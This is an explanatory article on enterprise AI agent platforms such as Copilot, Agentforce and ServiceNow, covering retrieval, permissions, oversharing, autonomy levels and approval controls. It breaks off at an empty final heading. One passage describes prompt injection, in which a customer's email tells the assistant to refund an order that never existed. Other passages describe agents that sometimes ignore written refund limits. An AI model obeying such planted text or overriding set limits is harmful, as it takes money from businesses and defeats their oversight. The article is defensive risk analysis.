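# Enterprise AI agent platforms with access to corporate data and business actions

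## What is an enterprise agent platform, and what is it connected to?

An enterprise agent platform is a product that lets AI agents read a company's data and act in its business systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI agents are the best known. Each connects a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to information the company already stores in software, such as email, documents, customer records and staff requests. The model can then use the company's order records to answer a question about last month's orders, and in many set-ups it can also change an order.

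An agent is a language model set up to choose and use software tools to carry out a task. Sellers use the word loosely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applied a stricter definition. It included only products that could work with little supervision, pursue a goal without being given the steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded instructions. In practice, a product needed write access to a computer and the ability to use tools at least three times without human help, so an assistant that only summarises documents would not have qualified. Thirteen of the 30 products were enterprise platforms.

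### A complaint and a refund

Suppose a customer complains to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. An employee asks the shop's AI assistant to reply to the customer and resolve the problem.

A language model produces only text, so the platform has to retrieve data and carry out actions for it. The platform sends the model the employee's request and a list of tools, with a short description of each. These tools might search the mailbox, look up an order, issue a refund or send a reply. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details needed to run it, such as the customer's name. The platform runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the platform stops it.

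In the kettle case, the first step is to find the complaint and any earlier correspondence. This is called retrieval, which means searching a company's data for relevant passages and giving them to the model with the question. The model does not need to have learned about the shop in training, because the platform supplies the relevant mail each time.

The order is stored in a different system, the customer database. To reach it, the agent needs a connector, which is a configured link to another system. Of the 13 enterprise platforms in the Index, eight use connectors to access customer databases and update the records there. Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to tools, so a company doesn't have to build a separate link for every pair of systems.

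The next step, issuing the refund, is a write action, meaning one that changes something outside the chat. Sending the reply is also a write action. A wrong summary does harm only if somebody relies on it, but a wrong refund takes money out of the account immediately. Staufer and colleagues similarly distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm through the people who act on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly.

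All of this happens inside the shop's tenant, its separate space within a cloud service that many organisations share. An administrator, usually someone in the IT department, controls what the tenant's users and agents may do, including which connectors are available, who may use which agent, and whether an agent may issue refunds.

The complaint in the example poses a risk because someone outside the company wrote it. The model receives both the employee's request and the customer's email as text, and nothing in how a language model works guarantees that it will treat the request as an instruction and the email only as information. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. A dishonest customer could include a sentence addressed to the assistant, asking for a refund on an order that never existed. The more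 tools the agent has, the more actions such a sentence can trigger.

### The three main products

Microsoft 365 is an office suite that includes Word, Excel, Outlook for email, Teams for meetings and chat, and SharePoint for shared files. Copilot, which Microsoft announced in March 2023, works across the whole suite. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, by Jared Spataro of Microsoft (2026), describes a single starting page with two modes: Chat for quick questions and Cowork for handing over a whole piece of work. A component called Work IQ selects the emails, files and chats relevant to the task. The models come from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and an automatic setting chooses among them. Companies can build their own agents in a companion product, Copilot Studio. In the kettle case, Copilot would find the complaint in the employee's mailbox and draft the answer.

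Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to record who their customers are, what they bought and what went wrong. Its Agentforce product provides agents that work with those records. Some help sales and support staff, and others talk to customers directly, for instance through a chat window on a company's website. *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (Ward, 2026) reports that employees can also search customer records and manage tasks from inside Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat program. In the kettle example, the order and the customer's history would be stored in Salesforce, and an Agentforce agent could deal with the complaint without an employee asking it to.

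Large organisations use ServiceNow to handle requests from their own staff, such as help with a forgotten password or a broken laptop, or access to a system. Each request becomes a ticket, which the software passes between staff until someone closes it. ServiceNow's agents can read the ticket, look up the fix and sometimes carry it out. The company is now also trying to sell to finance, procurement, legal and facilities departments, according to *ServiceNow Targets Back-Office AI Growth as EmployeeWorks Hits $100 Million* (Lincoln, 2026). If the shop's refund were large enough to need the finance department's approval, the request might well go through ServiceNow.

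The main rivals are Google's Vertex AI, Amazon's AgentCore, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, SAP's and Oracle's agents, and Workday (2026), which calls itself "the trusted agentic platform for HR, finance, and IT". Microsoft (2026) lists all of these except Workday among the outside platforms it is linking to Agent 365, its console for tracking a company's agents.

Vendors increasingly connect their products to one another's. In December 2026 Salesforce announced ChatGPTforce, a plug-in that lets ChatGPT use a company's Salesforce data and update its sales records. It follows similar links to Copilot and Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). The employee with the kettle complaint might therefore never open Salesforce. Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, told reporters that the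 permissions, workflows and controls a company has already set up "carry through" to the other assistant. How much protection they provide there depends on how well the company set them up.

### How many companies use them

Microsoft publishes the most data. By the summer of 2026, over 30 million people had paid Copilot licences. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) put this at about 6.75% of the Microsoft 365 base, which implies a base of about 445 million. By late October the base had reached 470 million paid seats, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026), but Microsoft gave no new count of Copilot users.

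Microsoft gave growth rates instead of totals. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that daily Copilot users rose nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July. Without starting numbers, these rates don't show how many people or tasks are involved, but they suggest that existing customers are using Copilot more. Large organisations are clearly buying it in bulk, since the number with more than 50,000 seats grew more than eightfold in a year.

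Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (19.5 billion gigabytes), Spataro writes. Every week its users add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion new files. These totals cover all of Microsoft 365, and most of its users have no Copilot licence, so the totals are a better guide to how much material Copilot could work on if licences spread than to how much it reads today.

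Microsoft announced in November 2026 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch that May. "Registered" means that an agent has an entry in an inventory. For agents from connected outside platforms, the entry records what the agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. For only some of these platforms, it also shows what users asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded. Each agent would count once in the total, whether it handles thousands of complaints a day or its creator no longer uses it.

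The count also includes agents from other companies' products, since Agent 365 copies in agents from connected platforms. An Agentforce agent can appear both there and in Salesforce's own count. The count may also be too low, since Microsoft is selling tools to discover "local and shadow" agents, which run on employees' machines or outside the IT department's view. The 50 million figure is best read as a sign of how many agents companies now have to track, and it doesn't measure how many are at work.

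Ward reported that Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or nearly 80 million a day, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated measure. The total includes other AI features as well as agents, and a "task" could be anything from a one-line summary to a completed refund. A year earlier, the company used different measures. Salesforce (2025) announced that Agentforce had passed 3.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Verdict reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, counted over 9,500 paid Agentforce deals, though a deal may cover a small firm or a multinational.

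In October 2026, ServiceNow raised its target for the annual value of the year's net new AI contracts to $1.70 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). Seats, registry entries, tasks and contract values measure different things, so these figures can't be used to rank the three companies. All the figures came from the companies themselves, mostly in announcements to investors or customers.

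### Five levels of autonomy

Agents vary a great deal in how much they do before a person steps in, even on the same platform. Staufer and colleagues describe this with a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues, based on the role left to the user. The table applies the scale to the broken kettle example.

| Level | The user's role | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator: directs the work and makes the decisions | The employee has the assistant find the order, reads it, asks for a draft reply and issues the refund personally |
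| L2 | Collaborator: plans and carries out the work jointly with the agent | The agent looks up the order and drafts the reply while the employee settles the amount and rewrites the apology |
| L3 | Consultant: gives advice when the agent needs it | The agent runs the case and asks the employee whether a full refund or a replacement is more suitable |
| L4 | Approver: consents to particular steps | The agent prepares the reply and the refund, then waits for the employee to press "approve" |
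| L5 | Observer: watches, or reads the record later | The complaint arrives, the agent refunds the customer, and the employee can see in the log that it did |

L2 was the minimum for inclusion in the Index. At L5, no employee in the running example needs to ask for anything. The customer's email can start the agent when it arrives, so the stranger who wrote it also decides when the agent runs.

A single product can span several levels. In ordinary chat, an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude acts once and waits for the next message, while the "deep research" mode in such products may work at L3 to L5. Likewise, a quick question in Copilot's Chat and a job handed to Cowork are probably at different levels, though users start both from the same page.

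Enterprise platforms separate building an agent from running it. The builder uses a visual canvas to choose what triggers the agent, which actions it may take and what limits apply. Eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help with this, at L1 or L2. Once the agent is live, it often operates at L3 to L5. Staufer and colleagues found that in six products, including Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, an event such as a new email or a changed database entry could trigger an agent, which then carried out the task with no human involved.

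These ratings are based on public documents and product demonstrations, without experimental testing. They describe the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so they reflect what a platform allows. Two shops with the same subscription might run their refund agents at L2 and L5, and the difference in setup may be small. In Breeze, the agent builder from the marketing-software company HubSpot, an agent's actions require approval by default, but the person who creates the agent can change that setting. Agents that start automatically can then work in the background without anyone's approval.

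## How does an assistant read a company's email and documents?

The kettle case began with retrieval. Microsoft documents how Copilot does this, so one question can be followed from start to finish.

### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks Copilot, "What did we promise the customer whose kettle arrived broken?" Copilot's software looks for relevant material before calling the language model. According to Microsoft, the software searches through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives Microsoft 365 programs access to an organization's emails, chats, calendars and files.

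The search relies on an index, a catalogue that Microsoft prepares in advance. An ordinary index finds documents that contain the words in the question. Copilot also has a semantic index, which stores each piece of text as a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an email about an "appliance damaged in the post" can match a question about a broken kettle.

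Microsoft describes two levels of semantic index. One covers the whole organisation and contains text-based files from SharePoint. The other covers a single user's mailbox and the documents that person has written, shared or commented on. Neither includes shared mailboxes, so if the complaint went to a common customer-service address, the index wouldn't contain it. Microsoft builds the index automatically for every Copilot customer. Administrators can exclude particular sites but can't turn the index off.

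Next comes the permission filter. The organisation-wide index covers files from many departments, but a search returns only those that the person asking may open. Copilot applies the same access controls as the rest of Microsoft 365, and it applies them before the model receives any text. The model therefore can't reveal a payroll file to someone without access to it, however cleverly that person words the question. (Whose permissions apply when an agent changes something is a separate matter.)

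The search returns a limited set of results. In a step called grounding, Copilot adds passages from these results to the employee's question and sends everything to the model. Prompt injection can enter at this step, as it did in EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft has since fixed.

After the model writes an answer, Copilot consults Graph and the index again, then shows the employee the result with citations. The employee can open the original email and check what the company promised. Microsoft recommends checking because Copilot can give an outdated answer if it draws on an old version of a file. In November 2026, Microsoft let administrators mark up to 100 SharePoint sites as authoritative, which raises them in Copilot's search results (Microsoft, 2026).

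### What Work IQ adds

Work IQ, the component that selects material for Copilot, now covers more than documents and mail. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) divides it into three layers.

The data layer brings in business records, including those from Dynamics 365 (Microsoft's sales and customer-service software) and, through connectors, from other companies' systems. The context layer contains the semantic index and information about who works with whom and which projects matter. It also has a memory, which holds the user's instructions and conclusions that Copilot draws from past chats. The third layer provides instructions and tools for particular tasks. For a difficult question, Copilot can combine several tools to search for and open documents.

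In the kettle case, Copilot might connect the complaint with the order record and a Teams call in which the supplier admitted to a faulty batch. Patton, who works for Microsoft, writes that this makes Copilot faster and more accurate than products that rely on connectors alone, but gives no measurements.

Work IQ is on by default for people with a paid Copilot licence, and each user can switch it off. Agents outside Copilot have also been able to use it since June 2026. Microsoft charges for this by usage and doesn't require a Copilot licence (Microsoft, 2026), so a company can no longer tell from its number of licences how many agents can search its data this way.

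### The salary file nobody looked for

Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they can already open, which is accurate for ordinary questions. Copilot still changes the risk, because people in most companies can open far more than they know about.

Oversharing means that files or records are open to more employees than anyone intended. An overshared salary file used to have some protection because hardly anyone knew it was there, and an employee had to come across the right site or think to search for it. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes an imaginary company whose budgeting site is open to the wrong people. The owner hasn't noticed because few employees know the site exists. Then a marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets, and the answer draws on that site.

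A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees and a million files, and 10,000 of those files (1%) are on sites open to all staff. One of the 10,000 is a Word document listing everyone's salary. The HR department meant it for six people, but all 2,000 employees can open it.

Copilot makes the salary list easier to find, although the number of people with permission to open it stays at 2,000. An employee who spent one minute on each of the 10,000 files would need about 167 hours, more than four working weeks. A keyword search would be much quicker, but the employee would have to decide to look. If the employee asks Copilot "Is my pay normal for my job?", it searches all 10,000 files by meaning, and the salary list would probably be among the closest matches. If 300 employees have Copilot and one in ten asks a similar question over a year, 30 people may see their colleagues' salaries without looking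 for them.

Whether Copilot can find a file may also depend on how the file was shared. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 files are open through links that work for anyone in the company, and the other 6,000 through site settings. Microsoft's indexing documentation states that such a link doesn't add a file to the organisation-wide index, and that the file enters an employee's personal index only once that employee has used the link. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) states that company-wide links make information available to Copilot automatically. If Microsoft's description is correct, an employee's question reaches 6,000 files plus any that employee has already opened by link, rather than all 10,000. A company could check its own tenant by sharing a harmless test file through such a link and asking about it from an ordinary employee's account that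 hasn't used the link.

Reliable measurements of oversharing are scarce. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites 2025 research by Concentric AI, which found that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 tenant was overshared. The figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Concentric sells data-security software and Petri gives neither the sample nor the method. Any such percentage also depends on who decides what counts as too widely shared. Microsoft's IT department, for example, counts overshared sites according to its own business rules (Johnson, 2026, *How Microsoft Does IT*).

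The evidence that companies weren't ready is better, though it comes from one experienced observer's judgement. In September 2026, Redmond wrote for Office 365 IT Pros that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions in its customers' tenants were "an unmanaged jungle". Abandoned sites were everywhere, many of them left over from Teams, which creates a site for each team. In Redmond's view, Copilot was safe at that time only where someone had prepared the source material for it.

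### Labels, rules and search limits

Companies can restrict what Copilot uses without changing who may open a file. The main tools are sensitivity labels, data loss prevention rules and limits on which sites Copilot searches.

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that an employee or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. Some labels also encrypt the file and set what each reader may do with it. Microsoft says Copilot can return text from an encrypted file only if the user has the right to view it and the right to copy from it, called EXTRACT. If the user can view but not copy, Copilot may link to the file but won't summarise it.

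A sensitivity label doesn't always stop Copilot from using a file. When an administrator sets up a label that encrypts files, Microsoft's default permission level includes the right to copy, so Copilot can still use them. A label that doesn't encrypt mainly marks the file as sensitive. Microsoft also notes that files don't inherit the label of the site they are stored on, so an HR site labelled "Highly Confidential" can contain a salary list with no label.

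Data loss prevention (DLP) rules set what software may do with sensitive material. One kind stops Copilot from using the content of files and emails that carry chosen labels. It became generally available in June 2025, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025). A blocked file can still appear among the citations, so an employee might learn that a document called "Redundancy plan" exists. Microsoft says the rule also doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. The rule also fails if the software doesn't apply it, as happened in 2026 when a bug caused Copilot to ignore labels.

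Another kind of DLP rule stops Copilot from answering a question that contains sensitive data, such as a credit card number. The rule checks only what the employee types, not attached files. It also wouldn't catch "Is my pay normal for my job?", which contains no sensitive data.

Neither kind protects a sensitive file that nobody has labelled. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests from May 2026 in which Copilot could use an unlabelled file containing sensitive information. The same tests covered the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, connected to SharePoint. All three refused files the user had no permission to open, but none followed a DLP rule written for Copilot. Microsoft competes with these products and tried only one request under each condition, so the tests show that the gap exists but not how often it matters. Microsoft also points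 out that some ChatGPT and Gemini connectors copy files out of SharePoint. The copy keeps the old permissions until the next update, so an employee who loses access to a file in the morning might still get answers from it that afternoon.

Search limits apply to whole sites. Restricted SharePoint Search, which Microsoft began rolling out in April 2024, limits company-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites. It is off by default, and when it is on, people can still find their own emails and chats, files colleagues shared with them directly, and files they recently used. It also narrows search for employees who don't have Copilot. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) calls Restricted SharePoint Search "a horrible but expedient solution".

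With the newer tool, Restricted Content Discovery, an administrator instead picks the sites to hide, and everything else remains searchable. Until July 2026, files on a hidden site could still appear if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft then removed this exception. The tool doesn't change permissions, so people who already have access to a file can still open it if they know where it is.

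A label or a DLP rule helps with the forgotten salary list only if a person or an automatic labelling system has recognised the file as sensitive, and Restricted Content Discovery helps only if someone has picked out the site. The list of approved sites is the only one of these tools that hides a site nobody has thought about. It is also the most disruptive, and Microsoft presents it as a way to gain time while administrators check permissions.

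### Were old permissions to blame?

Petri argues that Copilot worked as designed and that the fault lay with companies that had neglected their permissions for years. The argument has considerable merit, because switching Copilot off would leave the salary list open to the same 1,994 people. People made the same complaint before Copilot, when they blamed Delve, a Microsoft tool that suggested documents to employees, for exposing files that careless site permissions had left open.

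But the salary list can do harm only if someone who is able to open it also finds it, and Copilot made finding it much more likely. Petri acknowledges that none of these mistakes "felt catastrophic when access required a deliberate search". A loose permission that was a small risk in 2022 could become a serious one without anyone at the company changing it.

Some loose permissions had causes other than carelessness. Microsoft attributes most internal oversharing to configuration, including default sharing options set to "everyone". A site owner who accepted such a default may never have decided who should see the files. Wide sharing can also be deliberate. In Microsoft's own tenant, according to Johnson, files on sites labelled "Confidential" are shared by default with people across Microsoft, and only "Highly Confidential" sites default to named people. Microsoft supports this policy with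 required labels for every site, a six-month expiry period and regular reports on oversharing, all of which take continuing work.

Microsoft was also slow to add controls. It announced Copilot in March 2023, but the list of approved sites came 13 months later and the DLP rule for labelled files 27 months later. Early customers could still correct permissions or remove a site from search altogether, but they had to do more of the work by hand. Old permissions left the salary list open, and cleaning them up is the lasting fix, but the list became easy to find because Microsoft chose to put a much better search tool on top of those permissions.

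Microsoft's Channel Agent can reveal a file's contents to employees who aren't allowed to open it, even when the file's permissions are set correctly. The agent answers questions inside a Teams channel, a group conversation that many employees can read. It checks only the permissions of the person asking, so if a manager asks about a restricted report, colleagues who can't open the report may see the summary. Microsoft warns the person asking that this can happen, and administrators can turn the agent off.

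## How did these products move from answering questions to taking actions?

Copilot can expose a salary list just by finding and displaying text. Between 2023 and late 2026, the makers of enterprise platforms also enabled their software to act, mostly by having it take over jobs that employees had done: deciding when to start, working out the steps, operating other programs and, in some set-ups, giving the final approval.

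### 2023: Copilot drafts and the employee acts

Microsoft (2023) announced Copilot on 16 March 2023 as an aid to reading and writing. It would write first drafts in Word, summarise long email threads and suggest replies in Outlook, and list the action items from a meeting in Teams. A feature called Business Chat could turn a morning's meetings, emails and chats into a status update for the team. Microsoft told users, "You decide what to keep, modify or discard."

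Microsoft also warned that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong". Such errors were tolerable in a draft because an employee had to read and send it before it could affect anyone else. In the kettle case, the Copilot of 2023 could have written the apology, but the employee would still have had to send it and issue the refund.

When Microsoft announced it, Copilot could already carry out some commands inside an Office program, such as animating a slide. Microsoft expected it to take on more sophisticated tasks over time.

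Large companies could buy Copilot from 1 November 2023, according to Microsoft (2023). Later that month, the company introduced Copilot Studio, a tool for customising Copilot and building separate assistants with little or no programming. Plug-ins could connect these assistants to business systems from SAP, Workday and ServiceNow, but a user still had to open a chat and ask for something.

### Late 2024: an email can start an agent

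A year later, Microsoft made it possible for agents in Copilot Studio to start without a user's request. Before the change, according to an archived Microsoft release plan, an agent waited for a user's message, then chose among the topics and actions its builder had defined. The new triggers let an agent start when an email arrived, someone created a document or a row in a table changed.

Microsoft (2024) announced these "autonomous agents" in London in October 2024. Selected customers had been testing them since the spring, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Widens Copilot AI Agent Preview, Adds Templates* (2024). Any customer could try them from November, and Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025) lists them as generally available in March 2025.

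The builder of such an agent chooses the event that triggers it and writes instructions in ordinary language. When the event occurs, the model receives the instructions and the event's details, plans the steps and uses the tools the builder has allowed. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* describes an agent that starts when a new row is added to an SAP table. The agent summarises the case, looks up the employee assigned to it and emails that person the relevant documents. An agent can also run on a schedule, from hourly to monthly.

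The builder doesn't have to spell out every step, because the agent plans as it goes. It might therefore take different steps for two complaints about broken kettles. This helps with unusual cases, but it also means that testing ten complaints doesn't show the builder everything the agent may do with another one.

Microsoft added an activity log so builders could check each run, the steps taken and the reasons for them. The October announcement promised a complete log of past runs, but the release plan limited the first version to interactions with the agent's maker.

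Early customers did not necessarily use all the autonomy on offer. Pets at Home, a British pet-care chain, built an agent that compiled cases for skilled staff to assess in its profit protection team, which looks into possible losses. McKinsey, the consulting firm, worked with Microsoft to pilot an agent for taking on new clients. Microsoft reported that the pilot showed lead times could fall by 90% and administrative work by 30%, but those figures don't show how often the agent got something wrong.

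### How Agentforce chooses an action

As ETCentric noted, Salesforce had launched its own agent programme, Agentforce, in September 2024, a month before Microsoft's London announcement. Its earlier AI features, sold as Einstein, mostly drafted emails and summarised cases for sales and support staff. Agentforce agents could answer customers directly and change records.

In the original design, a builder divides an agent's work into topics. Each topic has a description of the requests it covers, instructions for handling them and a list of permitted actions. The kettle shop might have one topic for damaged goods, another for delivery dates and a third for product questions.

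When a customer writes "My kettle arrived broken", the model compares the message with the topic descriptions and picks the "damaged goods" topic. The platform then gives the model that topic's instructions and actions. The model uses those actions in the same loop as any other agent, perhaps starting with "find order".

Sorting requests into topics limits what the agent can do at any moment. If the refund action belongs only to damaged goods, the agent can't issue a refund while it is handling a question about delivery dates. The actions are often ordinary Salesforce automations, which do the same thing every time they run. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model, which chooses the topic, the action and the details to fill in. For example, "My kettle came a week late and it's cracked" could fall under either topic, and the customer's chance of a refund may depend on which one the model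 picks.

Written instructions are also not fully reliable. A builder can write "Never refund more than $50 without a manager's approval", but the model processes this rule as text and will usually, but not always, follow it. Suppose it breaks the rule in one of every 200 cases where the rule applies. Someone who tested the agent on 20 such cases would probably never see the mistake, but a retailer with 1,000 of them a day would have about five mistakes daily.

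Salesforce addressed this in 2025 with Agent Script, which lets builders write certain conditions and sequences of steps as fixed rules in code. The software enforces these rules, while the model still conducts the conversation and handles whatever the rules leave open. If the $50 limit is in code, the refund action doesn't run above that amount until a manager approves it.

A fixed rule is reliable only if the facts it checks are correct. The limit holds if the software takes the price from the order record, but if the model supplies the price after reading the customer's email, a mistaken or dishonest figure could get through even though the rule worked as written. Fixed rules also cover only the situations somebody anticipated, which was the main weakness of older chatbots. Salesforce gave up some of the model's flexibility by adding them, in return for predictable behaviour where money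 or personal data is involved.

### ServiceNow's supervised and autonomous modes

ServiceNow started with one of those older chatbots, Virtual Agent, which followed a designer's script with a question at each step and a branch for each expected answer. It could reliably reset a password but had trouble with requests nobody had planned for. ServiceNow then added language-model features, under the name Now Assist, that summarised tickets and drafted replies for support staff.

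Its AI agents also plan the work. Suppose a new employee asks for access to a finance folder. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the company's rule and the employee's manager, and works out that the next step is to grant access. For larger jobs, a coordinating program can divide the work among several agents.

In supervised mode, the agent waits for a person to approve the action, while in autonomous mode it grants the access and carries on. The agent may have read the same ticket and made the same plan in both cases, but only supervised mode gives a person the chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

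A company can require approval for some actions and not others. Letting an agent search help articles without approval carries little risk, while letting it open the finance folder to the wrong person could be serious. Supervised mode also takes staff time, nearly seven hours a day if a support team handles 400 access requests and each approval takes one minute. That is a strong reason to switch to autonomous mode once the agent seems reliable, even though nobody will then catch its rare mistakes before they take effect.

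### 2026: Cowork takes on whole tasks

Agents in Copilot Studio, Agentforce and ServiceNow need someone to set them up for a particular kind of work. With Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an employee can hand over a job that nobody has prepared an agent for. *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (Microsoft, 2026) introduced it on 9 March 2026 as a test with a limited set of customers. Cowork reached members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, on 30 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft accelerates agentic automation with Copilot Cowork for complex workflows* (2026).

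Microsoft's Copilot Cowork uses the technology behind Claude Cowork, from the AI company Anthropic. The employee describes the result they want, and Copilot Cowork draws on their emails, meetings, messages and files to write a plan. It then carries out the plan in the background across Word, PowerPoint, Outlook and other programs. *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, a Microsoft notice to administrators, says employees can see checkpoints and follow its progress.

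The employee can review, redirect or stop the work. Cowork also asks when something is unclear and submits recommended actions for approval, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Debuts Copilot Cowork, Bringing Claude Tech Into Office Workflows*. The employee keeps real control, but over less of the work than before. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces Microsoft's list of suitable jobs, which includes a response to a tender, a customer briefing and the documents a finance team prepares when it closes its books. Each involves dozens of small choices, such as which version of a sales figure to use. An employee who sees the plan at the start and the finished document at the end may approve those choices without knowing that Cowork made them.

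Agents were also becoming able to use programs that had no connector. A computer-using agent operates a program through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Such agents became generally available in Copilot Studio in May 2026, according to a blog listing alongside Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. A shop whose courier accepted damage claims only through an old web form could now have an agent fill it in.

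On 25 September 2026, Microsoft redesigned the Copilot app around three parts. Home brings Chat and Cowork together, Code builds small applications and automated workflows from a plain-language description, and Autopilot is a personal agent that keeps running. Microsoft said Copilot would soon send each request to Chat, Cowork or Code, so users would not need to choose a mode. But in the version Spataro described on 17 November, when Home became generally available, Copilot may recommend moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork and does so only if the employee agrees.

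### Autopilot

Cowork stops when it finishes a task, whereas Autopilot can work towards a continuing goal, such as keeping a purchase on schedule, for weeks without a new request.

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, an "always-on personal agent" (Microsoft, 2026). TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calling agents of this type "enterprise-grade Claws". "Claws" alludes to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously and acts for its owner. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft then reworked Scout and renamed it Autopilot.

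A small group of customers was due to start testing Autopilot at the end of September, and Microsoft began rolling it out to Frontier customers on 17 November. It is therefore still in early access. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that a broad release would depend on how testers rated it.

Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent*, published on 20 November, gives the fullest account of how Autopilot works. An employee creates an Autopilot in the Copilot app, names it and chooses from suggested goals. Autopilot then maps the employee's commitments, colleagues and working habits, proposes a plan, and starts once the employee approves it.

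Each Autopilot has its own identity in the Agent 365 console. It runs on dedicated computing power in Microsoft's cloud, so it keeps working after the employee shuts down their laptop. It can use Outlook, Teams and OneDrive (Microsoft's storage for personal work files), and plug-ins connect it to other agents and to business services from Microsoft and other companies.

With this access, Autopilot watches for new messages, tracks what people have promised and follows up. If a supplier's purchase order needs a decision by Friday, it can flag the deadline and list the possible responses. Colleagues can mention it in a Teams conversation and have it draft a document or book a call. Herrera also lists "reaching out to partners" among its tasks, so its messages may go to people outside the company.

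In Microsoft's expense-report example, the Autopilot agent finds the receipts in the employee's inbox, builds the report and opens the company's expenses website on what Microsoft calls a Remote Computer. It enters each item in the form, then asks the employee whether to submit it.

The protection that last decision offers depends on how carefully the employee makes it. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a demonstration at Ignite in which Autopilot prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and queued them for editing. An employee who spent 15 seconds on each reply could approve all 40 in ten minutes. Fifteen seconds is enough to notice a rude sentence, but probably too little to check whether a promised delivery date is right.

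Administrators can also choose whether to approve an agent's actions automatically. Microsoft doesn't state in the announcement whether this setting is on by default, or whether it would remove the check before the expense form is submitted. If automatic approval covers form submissions, two employees with the same product could have very different protection depending on what their IT departments chose, and the one with less might not know it.

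The other settings control who may have an Autopilot and whether it runs only in the cloud or also on computers the company manages. Administrators can see how much employees use it, which tools it uses most and what it costs. They need to watch the cost because Microsoft bills for Autopilot by usage, on top of the ordinary Copilot licence, and the agent can add charges even when its owner isn't working.

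### Close design, loose supervision

Staufer and colleagues found that people are closely involved in building an agent but much less in running it, which means people make many of the important decisions before the agent handles a real case.

Suppose the kettle shop's builder sets a rule that the refund agent pays any claim under $40 if the customer attaches a photograph of the damage. The agent handles 150 claims a day. In 2023, employees would have decided each claim separately, but now the builder's one decision applies to all of them. If the builder forgot that people can reuse an old photograph, the agent may keep paying such claims until somebody reads the log. However, correcting the rule once fixes every later case, while retraining a team of employees takes longer and works less evenly.

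Autopilot, which came after the Index, weakens the first half of that pattern. Its user picks from suggested goals and approves a plan that the software wrote, which takes much less thought than building an agent on a canvas. The finished agent may have wider access to the employee's work than the refund agent has to the shop's, and nobody may have thought through how it should handle unusual requests. The approvals it asks for along the way therefore matter more, but the administrator's setting can remove at least some of them.

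The table lists the main steps and what each left for a person to do.

| Date | Product | What the software could newly do | What remained for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, announced | Draft text and summarise emails, files and meetings | Ask, check the draft and take any action |
| November 2023 | Copilot on sale to large companies; Copilot Studio | Draw on other business systems through custom assistants | Build the assistant and start each conversation |
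| September 2024 | Salesforce Agentforce | Choose a topic and an action, then change a customer record | Define the topics, permitted actions and limits |
| November 2024 (preview), March 2025 (general release) | Event triggers in Copilot Studio | Start work when an email arrives, a record changes or a set time comes | Write the instructions and review the log |
| By 2025 | ServiceNow AI agents | Plan and carry out the steps needed to close a ticket | Approve actions in supervised mode; in autonomous mode, review afterwards |
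| March 2026 | Copilot Cowork, early access | Plan a whole task and work on it in the background | Describe the result, answer questions and approve recommended actions |
| May 2026 | Computer-using agents in Copilot Studio, general release | Operate programs through the screen, without a connector | Set the task and decide which programs the agent may use |
| November 2026 | Copilot Autopilot, early access | Pursue a goal for weeks, including while the employee is offline | Approve the first plan and the decisions it flags, unless an administrator has allowed automatic approval |

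## Whose authority does an agent use when it acts?

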